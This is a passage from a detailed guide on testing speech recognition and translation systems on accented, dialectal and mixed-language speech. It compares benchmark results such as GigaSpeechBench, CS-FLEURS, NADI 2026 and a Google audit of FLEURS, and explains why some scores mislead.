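Some rows in the full list have identical counts. Indian and Pakistani English, for example, both have 967 correct clips, so those rows may describe the same recordings. But Whisper-small identified 63% of the Malaysian clips in a separate, smaller sample, so the Malaysian figure looks reliable.

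Predicting the wrong language usually ruins the transcript. In a small trial, a Singaporean playing a hotel guest spoke English, and the system transcribed it as a string of Malay or Indonesian words, mostly the word for "a person" repeated. Nothing in the output matched what the speaker said, so the error looks quite different from one caused by a mispronounced word.

Feng and colleagues gave Whisper a better language detector without changing how it transcribes. On a test with five languages and many accents, the word error rate of Whisper-small fell from 139.4% to 31.7%, and that of the larger Whisper large-v3 fell from 40.4% to 28.6%. The larger model misidentifies the language less often, but still often enough to raise its error rate noticeably.

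*The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 93 accents and dialects of many languages, and the model correctly identified the language for 54.7% of the data. This figure overstates Whisper's difficulty with accents and dialects, because some of the recordings are in languages it was not trained on.

When everyone speaks only one language, the easy remedy is to set it by hand.

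### Six accents and six dialects in GigaSpeechBench

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) tested accents and dialects on a much larger scale. It has 690 hours of speech, including ten hours for each of six English accents and six Chinese dialects. Most of the speech comes from YouTube, where the researchers looked for channels whose titles, descriptions and comments pointed to the right region. They preferred conversation to scripted speech, and recent videos to older ones that systems might have trained on. A professional company then transcribed the recordings.

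These are the word error rates on accented English for three well-known systems, with the lowest rate that any of the fifteen systems reached:

| System | Indian | Filipino | Singaporean | Chinese | Japanese | Scottish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of fifteen | 7.0% | 10.8% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 15.3% | 23.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 17.6% | 27.2% |
| Azure Speech | 33.0% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 28.2% |
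| gpt-4o-transcribe | 17.1% | 38.0% | 35.9% | 66.1% | 38.6% | 43.6% |

Scottish English was the hardest accent for twelve of the fifteen systems, and Indian English was the easiest for fourteen. Most Scots grow up speaking English and most Indians learn it as a second language, so native speakers are not necessarily easier to recognise.

The benchmark has no American or southern English speakers recorded in the same way, so it is hard to tell how much each accent raises the error rate. The closest thing to a baseline is its set of English recordings on twelve professional subjects, which also come from online video. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 5.7% on medicine and 13.6% on artificial intelligence, with the other subjects in between. Its rate on Indian English is within that range, and its rate on Scottish English is twice the rate for artificial intelligence.

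In the table, Azure had a WER of 33.0% on Indian English, while twelve of the other fourteen systems stayed below 12%. gpt-4o-transcribe had a WER of 66.1% on Chinese-accented English, while no other system went above 37.1%. Skipped passages or a wrongly detected language could cause error rates this high just as easily as an unfamiliar accent. Tu and colleagues do not break the errors down by type, so the cause is unknown.

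For Chinese dialects they report character error rates, from seventeen systems:

| System | Yue | Wu | Xiang | Jin | Min | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunASR-Realtime (lowest on all six) | 6.1% | 17.0% | 19.9% | 22.8% | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Azure Speech | 11.8% | 33.7% | 43.3% | 36.5% | 67.2% | 58.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 39.8% | 73.3% | 60.6% | 53.8% | 69.1% | 66.1% |
| gpt-4o-transcribe | 19.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 74.3% |

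These error rates are far higher than those for accented English, and the gaps between systems are wider. On Yue, the group that includes Cantonese, Whisper had more than six times the error rate of FunASR-Realtime. Several of the benchmark's builders work at Alibaba, which makes FunASR-Realtime, so the result calls for some caution. But a gap this large more likely reflects how much dialect speech each company trained on.

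Scores for the different dialects are not comparable. The references for Min are translations into Mandarin, because the researchers found the relation between Min's sounds and Chinese characters too complex. So a system that translated Min into Mandarin would score better than one that accurately transcribed the speech. The Yue and Wu recordings come from existing collections, so some systems may have trained on similar material.

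Some dialects also have no standard written form, so the transcribers chose characters that roughly match the sound. Different characters can fit equally well, and a system that picks a different one from the transcriber is marked wrong. Some of the 43.2% error rate for Gan may come from such mismatches.

### Nepali-accented English

In November 2026, Dahal and Dahal reported one of the largest performance gaps in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They recorded 57 speakers, tested four open recognisers on the recordings, and compared the results with those the developers had published for LibriSpeech, a standard set of clean English audiobook recordings.

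| System | LibriSpeech | Nepali-accented English |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large | 3.00% | 38.15% |
| Conformer Large | 2.20% | 38.30% |
| Conformer Small | 3.70% | 46.00% |
| Whisper Small | 3.43% | 55.00% |

It is tempting to read the table as the cost of a Nepali accent, about 35 percentage points for Whisper Large. But the two sets of recordings differ in more than accent:

- **The text.** Each Nepali speaker answered 22 prompts. Eleven were sentences chosen to cover the sounds of English, ten were about subjects such as technology and history, and one asked for a spontaneous answer. LibriSpeech consists of passages from books.
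- **The recording conditions.** The speakers recorded themselves through a website, on their own devices. Dahal and Dahal rated about half of the sessions as clean and 42% as having mild noise.
- **The reference transcripts.** Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the references for the spontaneous answers. Wherever Gemini misheard a speaker, a system that got the words right would lose points.
- **The scoring.** The LibriSpeech figures come from the developers, who may have used different normalisation rules.

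Dahal and Dahal say that their comparison is not a controlled estimate of the effect of accent. The accent probably explains some of the gap, but other evidence suggests it does not explain all of it. The error rate nearly doubled in the matched comparison of Singaporean and American English, but rose almost thirteenfold in Dahal and Dahal's comparison. Whisper large-v3 also had a WER of only 7.9% on the Indian English in GigaSpeechBench. This evidence is indirect because neither accent is Nepali. Isolating the effect of accent would require recordings of people with a standard accent reading the same prompts through the same website.

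### Does an accent always cost accuracy?

Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, recorded an Australian, an Indian and a northern Chinese speaker discussing research papers on language technology. If any accent outside the American mainstream made recognition harder, and a second-language accent made it harder still, the Australian should have had the lowest error rates. In May 2026 they reported these:

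| System | Australian | Indian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper API | 18.2% | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

Whisper made about half as many errors on the Indian speaker as on the Australian speaker. CrisperWhisper also did slightly better on the Indian speaker, while Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did slightly worse.

PAREDA has only one speaker per accent, so the effect of an accent cannot be separated from the effect of the speaker's own voice and habits. The Indian speaker is a lecturer and the other two are students, and a lecturer may well have more practice at speaking clearly. The comparison between systems is also unfair to Whisper and Phi-4, because Jin and colleagues made the reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, and any errors they missed were counted as correct.

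On its own, PAREDA is weak evidence about Indian and Australian English in general. But its results agree with those of GigaSpeechBench, where fourteen of fifteen systems did best on ten hours of Indian English from many speakers. An accent evidently does not always reduce accuracy. A more defensible claim is that recognisers do badly on accents that are rare in their training data, and online video probably contains a lot of Indian English.

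Other properties of the speech can matter more than accent. When Jin and colleagues sped up the recordings by half, every system made more errors on every speaker. CrisperWhisper's error rate rose from 5.1% to 25.6% on the Australian speaker and from 4.1% to 17.1% on the Indian speaker. The smallest Whisper model got 35 of 117 occurrences of technical terms wrong, but only 62 of 966 grammatical words such as *a* and *can*. It transcribed "how many n-grams they get right" as "how many enzymes they get ripe". A tester who finds a high error rate in one group should check how fast its members spoke and what they talked about before blaming the accent.

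### Progress since 2020

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy comes from a 2020 US study in which Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers on more than 2,000 matched utterances. The WER was roughly twice as high for speakers of African American English as for white speakers. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it mainly to how the systems handled the sounds. Comparing identical phrases cannot detect errors caused by grammar, but Mojarad and Tang's later result on missing verbs shows that these also occur in ordinary conversation.

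Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, but unevenly. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. The systems were consistently good on mainstream American English, but the gap between it and minority accents did not reliably shrink over time. Sometimes a newer generation was much worse on a minority accent than the one before it, by as much as 65 percentage points of WER. People who depend on a recogniser for such speech need to test it again after an update, even if its published scores have improved.

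## Translating mixed-language and dialectal speech

Speech translation systems have to handle the same accents, dialects and language switches as speech recognisers, and also express the meaning in another language. There are two main designs.

A cascade runs a recogniser and passes the transcript to a text translator. The translator receives only the transcript, so the recogniser's errors carry over into the translation. When Azure transcribed a Persian speaker's *final exam* as "my dear file", a text translator would have received only the wrong phrase. But developers can train each half of a cascade separately, on plentiful transcribed speech and translated text, and a tester can read the transcript to see which half failed.

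A direct system translates speech with a single model, as Whisper does in its translation mode. It doesn't have to choose a spelling or script for the original words. But training one requires recordings paired with translations, and very few exist for mixed speech. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Code-Switch Speech Translation with Semantic Space Alignment*, work around the shortage by also training on ordinary transcribed speech and single-language translation data.

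Some recent direct systems are audio language models, which use a large language model as the decoder, as Kimi-Audio does.

### Comparing the designs in Hearing to Translate

In December 2025, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs*, introduced a test suite called Hearing to Translate and ran 22 systems on it:

- four speech models that translate directly: Whisper, SeamlessM4T, Canary and OWSM;
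- twelve cascades, which use each of those four as the recogniser and one of three language models (Aya Expanse, Gemma 3 or Tower+) as the translator;
- six audio language models, including Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni.

Four of the suite's sixteen datasets cover accents, dialects and code-switching. CommonAccent has short clips of English, German, Spanish and Italian, with 4 to 16 varieties of each. In ManDi, 36 people read the same poems and passages in Standard Mandarin and in their own regional dialect. CS-Dialogue contains spontaneous Mandarin conversations with English words mixed in, and CS-FLEURS contains mixed-language sentences that bilinguals read aloud.

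Most of the datasets in the suite have no reference translations, so Papi and colleagues relied on software that estimates a translation's quality without one. Their main measure, xCOMET, gives higher scores to better translations, and they set it to give the worst score to any output in the wrong language. When two scores differ by two points or more, human judges tend to agree with the ranking.

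On the Mandarin–English conversations, the best cascade and the best audio language model were practically tied:

| System | Design | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | Audio language model | 79.1 |
| Whisper + Aya | Cascade | 78.8 |
| Seamless + Aya | Cascade | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Audio language model | 70.3 |
| Whisper alone | Direct | 69.7 |
| Seamless alone | Direct | 65.0 |

Papi and colleagues conclude that audio language models are more resilient to code-switching. These figures support that only for Voxtral, since the other audio language models all scored at least six points below every cascade built on Whisper. Voxtral and Whisper + Aya, which both include a large language model, scored nine points higher than Whisper alone, although all three share the same speech encoder. This suggests that a strong language model matters more here than whether the system transcribes the speech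 before translating it.

For accented English translated into other languages, by contrast, Seamless scored 90.1 alone and 91.7 with Aya, both ahead of every system that didn't include Seamless. Papi and colleagues attribute this to its speech encoder. That fits the evidence that accents mostly cause errors in recognizing sounds, which a later language model can only partly repair. For accented speech translated into English, Qwen3-Omni scored highest, at 88.0.

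For the Mandarin dialects, they report how much of its score a system loses when the speaker changes from the standard language to a dialect:

**gap = 100 × (standard score − dialect score) / standard score**

The cascades lost between 32% and 49%, the audio language models between 14% and 28%, and Whisper on its own only 4.6%. But a small gap can mean that a system is poor at both the standard language and dialect. A hypothetical system that scores 40 on the standard language and 38 on dialect has a gap of 5%, while one that scores 80 and 50 has a gap of 37.5% but is better on both. OWSM on its own had the smallest gap, 1.8%, but also the lowest score of any system on the Mandarin–English conversations, 30.4.

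The result for Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni is more convincing because they translate clear, standard speech about as well as the best cascades. Their smaller gaps (18% and 20%) therefore probably reflect a real advantage on dialect.

The scores are less certain on mixed-language and dialectal speech. Human judges checked only 60 translations per language pair, from three of the systems, and all of them came from a general dataset not focused on dialects or language mixing. The correlation between their ratings and xCOMET was 0.46. Papi and colleagues' fairest comparison, between Qwen3-Omni and cascades using the same language model, also used only general datasets. Qwen3-Omni usually won by a small margin, but it is unknown whether it would also win on mixed speech.

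An earlier comparison, *End-to-End Speech Translation for Code Switched Speech* (2022), found direct models more accurate than cascades on mixed Spanish and English conversations. Cascades did not usually use large language models for translation at the time, which may explain why later results differ.

### Whisper on CS-FLEURS

*CS-FLEURS* (Yan, Hamed and colleagues, September 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on transcribing mixed speech and translating it into English. It scored the transcripts by character error rate (CER) and the translations by BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a translation shares more short word sequences with a reference translation. Each row compares mixed speech with single-language speech in the same matrix languages.

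| Speech | CER, single-language → mixed | BLEU, single-language → mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 languages mixed with English, human readers | 8.4% → 19.8% | 30.2 → 47.3 |
| 16 languages mixed with English, synthetic voices | 7.6% → 18.5% | 27.0 → 23.8 |
| 60 pairs with no English, synthetic voices | 14.2% → 36.1% | 26.3 → 20.7 |

The CER more than doubled in every row. BLEU fell only moderately on the synthetic speech and rose by more than half on the human recordings. Yan and colleagues conclude that translating mixed speech is easier than transcribing it.

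The rise may simply come from copying English words. In *bahar accha weather hai* ("the weather outside is nice"), a system translating into English can write *weather* exactly as it heard it. Copying helps especially in CS-FLEURS, because the English words in its mixed sentences come from the English version of the same sentence. If that version is also the reference translation, as seems likely, every correctly copied word will match.

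One way to test this is to translate the same mixed speech into a language that the speakers do not use. Alastruey, Sperber and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Real-World Streaming Speech Translation for Code-Switched Speech*, did so with Spanish–English telephone calls (the Fisher collection) and casual conversations (the Miami collection). They added German translations to the existing English ones and ran one model on both the transcripts and the audio. These are its BLEU scores:

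| Input and target | Fisher, mixed | Fisher, single-language | Miami, mixed | Miami, single-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript into English | 41.8 | 35.5 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
| Transcript into German | 24.3 | 23.7 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Speech into English | 23.3 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| Speech into German | 12.2 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

When the model translated transcripts into English, mixed sentences scored 6 points higher than single-language ones in Fisher and 18 points higher in Miami. When it translated them into German, the advantage was less than one point. This fits the copying explanation but is not conclusive, because the mixed and single-language sets contain different sentences and the model was weak, especially on speech.

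Copying cannot explain all of the CS-FLEURS results. The 60 pairs in the last row combine languages such as Arabic and French, so they contain no English to copy. BLEU still fell by only about a fifth, while CER rose to two and a half times its previous level.

Part of this contrast comes from writing systems. Of the 60 pairs, 51 combine languages with different scripts, and Whisper's CER was 40.7% on those and 9.9% on the pairs that share a script. Each word written in the wrong script counts against a transcript, a problem that English translations avoid because they use only one script. Whisper may therefore capture the meaning of mixed speech better than its transcripts suggest. The size of this difference is hard to estimate because a rise in CER can't be compared directly with a fall in BLEU.

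The synthetic English pairs in the second row further complicate the copying explanation, because their BLEU fell even though they contain English words. They contain less English than the human recordings, however. Across the twelve language pairs the two sets share, the average Code-Mixing Index is 17.2 for the synthetic speech and 25.5 for the human speech. Copying may help only when there is enough English to outweigh the extra errors from mixing.

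A better test would be to translate the same CS-FLEURS recordings, along with single-language versions of the same sentences, into a language that does not appear in the recordings. The rise in BLEU should disappear if copying explains it. A system that handles mixed speech well should score about the same on both versions, whatever the target language. Yan and colleagues leave targets other than English to future work, but human translations of the underlying sentences already exist in 101 languages. The test would need a system other than Whisper, which translates only into English.

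The same problem can arise with other target languages. *TUNIFRA* (Choux, Avila and colleagues, 2025) provides 15 hours of Tunisian Arabic with French translations. Tunisians often mix French into their Arabic, so copying would help most when the target is French.

### Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and German dialects

Few people had tested the translation of Arabic dialect speech until recently. *WhiteHouse* (Bougares, Mdhaffar and Estève, 2026) added English translations to an existing collection of recordings in eight dialects and found that leading systems performed poorly on them. A competition used this data in July 2026. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall BLEU of 14.2 for the best entry, from Birzeit University's Sense team, and 5.5 for Whisper large-v3.

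| BLEU by country | Jordan | Palestine | Egypt | Yemen | Algeria | Morocco | Mauritania | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | 27.5 | 20.3 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 21.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 |

The scores near zero probably have causes other than the difficulty of the dialects. Palestinian and Jordanian Arabic are closely related, yet Whisper scored 0.4 on one and 21.6 on the other. Whisper may have produced Arabic text instead of English, which would leave almost no words in common with the reference. Every system scored near zero on the Emirati data, so the recordings and references may not match. Sullivan and colleagues do not explain these scores, and until someone does, the overall averages are a poor measure of how well either system translates dialect.

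A cascaded system did somewhat better on related dialects a year earlier. Jon (2025), in *ALADAN at IWSLT25 Low-resource Arabic Dialectal Speech Translation Task*, reports a BLEU score of 20.0 for North Levantine Arabic, though on different recordings. Crowd-sourced translations improved the system when little other training data was available, but not when it already had a large, high-quality Levantine collection.

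Researchers are also trying a design between the two. The model in *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026) takes dialect speech in Japanese, Chinese or German, writes the sentence in the standard language, and then writes an English translation. Like a cascade, it produces an intermediate text that a tester can inspect, but because one model does every step, it can still use the audio when translating.

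Translation can also test whether a system understands a dialect. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) uses it this way because a system has to work out the meaning of the whole utterance to translate it. Scoring an English translation also avoids the problem of dialects without a settled spelling.

### What a translation test set needs

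A translation test set needs recordings, transcripts, a rule for handling embedded words, and reference translations or at least people who can judge the output.

Translators have to know the dialect as well as the target language. Someone who knows only standard English could easily take the Newcastle word *wor* ("our") for "were" or "war", and any system that translated the word correctly would then lose points. Translators should also hear the recording, because a translation made only from the transcript repeats any mistakes in it.

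A second person who knows the dialect should review the translations. The reviewers of *Alexandria* (2026), a collection of written conversations in Arabic dialects, separately check whether each translation is faithful, uses the right level of formality and gets the gender of speaker and listener right. The collection records dialects down to individual Palestinian villages, so a translator from the right country may still not know the right dialect.

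Even good translators word the same sentence differently. In *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a set of 6,000 written entries in five regional dialects of Bangla, the annotators' English translations had an overlap score of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical wording. A system could translate perfectly and still score well below the maximum against a single reference translation. Adding a second reference for each sentence, or having people rate a sample, reduces this problem.

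The rule for embedded words depends on the target language. Take an invented Spanish sentence with two English words, *Tengo que mandar el report antes del deadline*:

| Target | Reference translation | What the rule has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| English | I have to send the report before the deadline | Whether to keep the speaker's own English words or allow synonyms |
| Spanish | Tengo que mandar el informe antes de la fecha límite | Whether *deadline* may stay, since many bilingual speakers would keep it |
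| German | Ich muss den Bericht vor dem Abgabetermin schicken | Whether *Deadline*, now also a German word, counts as correct |

Some English-looking words can't be copied into an English translation. A German who says *Handy* means a mobile phone, so the English reference should use "phone". Names should normally stay untranslated, in the target language's usual spelling.

Translators need to know before they start whether to keep or replace words like *deadline*. If one keeps the English word in the Spanish reference and another replaces it, the same output will gain or lose points depending on who translated the sentence. Marking the reference words that the speaker had already said in the target language also helps, because a tester can then score them separately from the words the system had to translate and see how much of a good result came from copying.

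## What a FLEURS score measures

Before recording anyone, a tester should check whether an existing benchmark measures what they need to know. The usual candidate is FLEURS, which Microsoft AI calls "the standard multilingual benchmark" in *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026). A good FLEURS score shows that a system can transcribe people reading formal sentences in one language. In some of the FLEURS test sets, that language is not the one the label suggests.

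### The making of FLEURS

*FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) is based on FLoRes-101, an earlier test for text translation. For FLoRes-101, professional translators put 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia and sister sites, such as the travel guide Wikivoyage, into 101 languages. *FLEURS* turned the 2,009 publicly released sentences into speech.

The FLEURS team asked three native speakers of each of 102 languages, including English, to read each sentence aloud. Other workers then checked the recordings and discarded any that did not match the sentence. In the first release, about 21.5% of the sentences had no valid recording left. The team kept noisy recordings as well as quiet ones and did not clean up the sound. The dataset has about 12 hours of speech per language.

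FLEURS uses 1,509 sentences for training, 150 for development and 350 for testing. No speaker in the test split appears in the other two, so a system cannot score well just by learning a particular voice. The test split averages nearly three hours of speech and about 16,000 words per language.

FLEURS stands for "Few-shot Learning Evaluation of Universal Representations of Speech". Conneau and colleagues wanted to see how well a model pretrained on a lot of speech could learn a language from the few hours in the training split. Companies now quote FLEURS scores mainly to compare finished systems, which requires only the test split.

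FLEURS has the same sentences in every language, so easier topics can't explain why a system does better in Polish than in Lao. Word error rates (WERs) are still only roughly comparable between languages, because some languages use one long word where others use several.

Testers can also use FLEURS for speech translation and language identification. Each sentence has the same number in every language, so a tester can play the Swahili recording of a sentence to a translation system and score the output against the Thai version. For language identification, the tester plays a clip and checks whether the system names the right one of the 102 languages.

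The first FLEURS results, from 2022, are now out of date. After further training on FLEURS itself, the better of two baseline models had an average character error rate (CER) of 14.1%, and 24.6% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The models also wrote many Urdu sentences in the script used for Hindi, a language that sounds much the same. The better language-identification baseline was correct 73.3% of the time.

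### Google's audit

Google researchers helped build FLEURS, and another group at Google later audited it. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also covers Mozilla's Common Voice and VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. The group ran automatic checks on every language, such as how much of the audio contains speech, and asked colleagues to review the text and audio of 100 random sentences in their native languages.

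| FLEURS set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Arabic (Egypt) | 98.6% of the 2,827 transcripts are in Modern Standard Arabic and none are in dialect |
| Cantonese (Hong Kong) | 89.8% of the 3,120 transcripts are in Standard Written Chinese, which is largely based on Mandarin; the rest have no words that mark them as either |
| Fula (Senegal) | Only the dialect spoken across Senegal, although the Guinean one has the most speakers |
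| Cape Verdean Creole | Only the variety of the southern islands |
| Danish | Less than half of the audio is speech |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 72.7% of the transcripts are in Bokmål and 8.8% in Nynorsk, the other written standard; the rest are mixed or neutral |
| Serbian | Transcripts in both Cyrillic and Latin letters |

Some of these are faults in the label. Lau and colleagues suspect that whoever named the Arabic set needed a country code, found none for Modern Standard Arabic, and chose Egypt as the nearest fit. The set may be a good test of Modern Standard Arabic, but its label could mislead a company that serves callers in Cairo into assuming that the sentences are in Egyptian dialect.

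The Danish data has a different problem. Lau and colleagues listened to the training recordings and found speakers too far from the microphone. This would mostly hurt a developer who trains on the set or counts its hours of audio. The error rate on the Danish test split may be sound, since they traced the fault only to the training data.

FLEURS has several advantages over Common Voice. The Common Voice set for Taiwanese Southern Min consists mostly of single words and short phrases, and its Zulu set has one speaker. A typical FLEURS recording is a full sentence lasting 9 to 24 seconds.

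### Good scores on the wrong variety

Word and character error rates only measure how far an output is from its reference. If the reference is in the wrong language variety and the system writes in that variety too, the score is good.

Take an invented Cantonese example. "He isn't here" is 他不在這裏 in Standard Written Chinese and 佢唔喺度 in everyday spoken Cantonese. Not one character is the same. A Hong Kong reader can pronounce the formal sentence with Cantonese sounds, which is presumably what the FLEURS speakers did. Suppose a recogniser always writes the formal version:

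| What the speaker does | Reference | Output | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the formal sentence aloud | 他不在這裏 | 他不在這裏 | 0% |
| Says it as people do at home | 佢唔喺度 | 他不在這裏 | 125% |

The 125% is five errors (four wrong characters and one extra) divided by the four characters in the reference. The system is translating everyday speech into a formal register, which may suit a newsreader's subtitles but not a transcript of an interview. A tester using FLEURS alone would only get results like the first row and wrongly conclude that the system handles Cantonese.

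Lau and colleagues report that Whisper large-v3 does this, switching unpredictably between the two varieties. They cite experiments from 2025 in which Whisper wrote Cantonese speech in the wrong register until researchers trained it further on purely Cantonese data. They also note that a smaller model distilled from Whisper had a WER of 46.1% on Common Voice's Cantonese recordings, against 10.8% for the original.

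Companies still advertise FLEURS scores. ElevenLabs' *Free Cantonese Speech to Text Transcription* reports a WER on FLEURS Cantonese of 5.9% for its Scribe v1 and 13.2% for Whisper large-v3. In GigaSpeechBench, Whisper had a CER of 39.8% on Yue, the group that includes Cantonese. The gap between the two Whisper results is only suggestive because the recordings and scoring differ, but a buyer who wanted to transcribe Cantonese conversation would be unwise to rely on the FLEURS figure.

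The same mistake can also make a score worse than it should be. Lau and colleagues trained a recogniser on Norwegian Bokmål and tested it on FLEURS, which is mostly Bokmål, and Common Voice, which is mostly Nynorsk. The WER was 23.8% on FLEURS and 49.1% on Common Voice. Deletion and insertion rates were about the same on both, and nearly all of the difference came from substitutions. The researchers read through the substitutions and found that most were the Bokmål spelling of the word the speaker had said, so the recogniser was often marked wrong for a word it had recognised correctly.

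### Which languages are sound?

Native speakers checked 26 of the 102 FLEURS sets. Lau and colleagues name faults in the Arabic, Cantonese, Fula, Cape Verdean Creole, Danish and Norwegian sets. They name none in the other 20: Amharic, Catalan, Chichewa, English, Greek, Hausa, Igbo, Japanese, Korean, Lingala, Luganda, Mandarin, Oromo, Persian, Russian, Shona, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

That is weaker evidence than a pass, because the audit does not list the sets that passed. A sample of 100 sentences will show if a whole set is in the wrong variety, but it has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one sentence in a hundred.

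There is also direct evidence of errors in two of the 20. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) describes how native speakers found and fixed mistakes in the translated sentences for Hausa, Zulu, Northern Sotho and Xitsonga. FLEURS includes all of these languages except Xitsonga. According to *Swivuriso* (2025), a paper on South African speech data, the reviewers went through the two parts of FLORES from which FLEURS takes its text.

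Lau and colleagues ran only automatic checks on the remaining 76 languages, and these usually cannot detect a wrong dialect or register. A tester who speaks one of these languages can repeat the manual check in an afternoon by reading and listening to 100 random sentences and asking whether the system's future users talk like that.

Volunteers have continued to improve the translated sentences. The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI) maintains a revised version called FLORES+, and lists better Norwegian Bokmål translations among its 2025 contributions. But the FLEURS recordings are of people reading the old sentences, and no corrected release seems to have followed. According to its documentation, the benchmarking tool EvalScope offers the Hong Kong set as "Cantonese" by default. As late as October 2026, developers were including the Arabic, Cantonese, Danish, Fula and Cape Verdean sets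 in their averages.

### Scores in 2026

The best systems now make very few errors on the major languages in FLEURS. The *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company iFlytek, gives average error rates for three groups of languages, combining WER for some languages with CER for others. The last column shows results on iFlytek's own recordings from uses such as meetings and voice assistants, in the same 14 languages as the first column.

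| System | FLEURS, 14 major languages | FLEURS, 20 more | FLEURS, 64 more | iFlytek's recordings, 14 major languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark-Audio 1.0 | 2.81% | 6.30% | 31.89% | 7.75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.36% | 8.38% | 20.09% | 13.37% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 3.47% | 6.65% | 28.66% | 10.86% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 3.96% | 12.08% | 39.00% | 11.41% |

An average FLEURS score depends heavily on which languages it includes. Spark-Audio has the lowest error rate on the 14 major languages, but across all 98 languages in the table it averages 22.5% and Gemini averages 15.3%. Some of the errors in the group of 64 languages are probably not caused by the systems, since that group contains the Cantonese, Danish, Norwegian and Serbian sets.

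This makes the headline figures in product announcements hard to compare. Microsoft reports an average WER of 5.2% over 60 languages, which it says puts its model first (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* had reported 5.04%, or 5.50% for live audio, on "a set of top languages and locales" that it does not name. Google's figure is lower, but it may cover fewer or easier languages. Microsoft's earlier average, from April 2026, covered 25 languages, mostly European and large Asian ones.

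Error rates for the major languages are also too low to show much difference between systems. On English, Spark-Audio has a WER of 2.25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.70%. In a test of about 16,000 words, that is a difference of about 70 errors, spread over only 350 different sentences. A few mistakes in the references, or a different rule for writing numbers, could eliminate that difference.

Many of the remaining errors are probably names and specialist terms. MAI-Transcribe-1.5, the predecessor of Microsoft's current model, accepts a list of words to listen for, and Microsoft reports that using a list lowered the model's WER on FLEURS by 30%. Microsoft does not explain in its announcement how it chose the words. If they came from the reference transcripts, a customer who has to guess the words in advance would gain less.

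### Speech that FLEURS leaves out

A FLEURS score does not measure how well a system handles spontaneous speech, because the recordings are of people reading sentences aloud. Readers do not search for words, start again or talk over each other. Workers also checked the recordings and removed any that did not match the text, so most slips are gone. The sentences are formal too. Lau and colleagues asked native speakers whether the sentences resembled everyday conversation, and speakers of several languages said they read like an encyclopedia.

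iFlytek's results give some idea of the cost. On its own recordings, every system made between 2.8 and 4 times as many errors as on FLEURS, in the same 14 languages. iFlytek chose these recordings and may have trained on similar ones, so its lead over the other systems deserves some suspicion. The rise in error is harder to dismiss, because it also affects iFlytek's own system. Noise and subject matter probably explain part of it.

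FLEURS doesn't test mixed-language speech, because its translators wrote each sentence in one language, apart from names and loanwords. Microsoft's announcement for MAI-Transcribe-2 says that the model supports mixtures such as Hindi with English and Spanish with English. The model's 5.2% on FLEURS is not evidence for that claim, and Microsoft gives no score for mixed speech. CS-FLEURS does test mixed speech, and Whisper transcribed it much less accurately than single-language speech.

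FLEURS has one set per language, usually tied to one country. The English is American, the Portuguese is Brazilian and the Spanish is Latin American. All the readers are native speakers, so the sets contain no second-language accents such as Nepali-accented English. Google says that Gemini 3.5 Transcribe handles "regional accents and diverse dialects", but a FLEURS score cannot support that claim.

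FLEURS also lacks whole languages. It includes Central Kurdish but not Northern Kurdish, which most Kurdish speakers use. *FLEURS-Kobani* (Jaff and Mohammadamini, 2026) provides Northern Kurdish recordings of 2,000 of the same sentences, made with 31 speakers at the University of Kobani in Syria. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 28.1% on these recordings, even after further training on Northern Kurdish.

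Jaff and Mohammadamini also describe problems with recording people reading aloud. They had to reject 2,735 of 7,897 recordings, more than a third. Some were too quiet, too noisy or cut off, because the volunteers used their own phones. In others, the speaker had mispronounced a word so badly that it was hard to recognise. Many volunteers had started studying Kurdish only in seventh grade, as an optional subject, and read it haltingly although it was their native language. They pronounced the foreign names and abbreviations common in these sentences in so many ways that Jaff and Mohammadamini gave up enforcing a correct pronunciation.

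## Deciding what a local test set must cover

Before recording anyone, a tester should write down the decision that the test has to inform, because different decisions need different recordings. Take an invented hospital in Houston that wants to transcribe phone calls from patients who mix Spanish and English. It might want to know:

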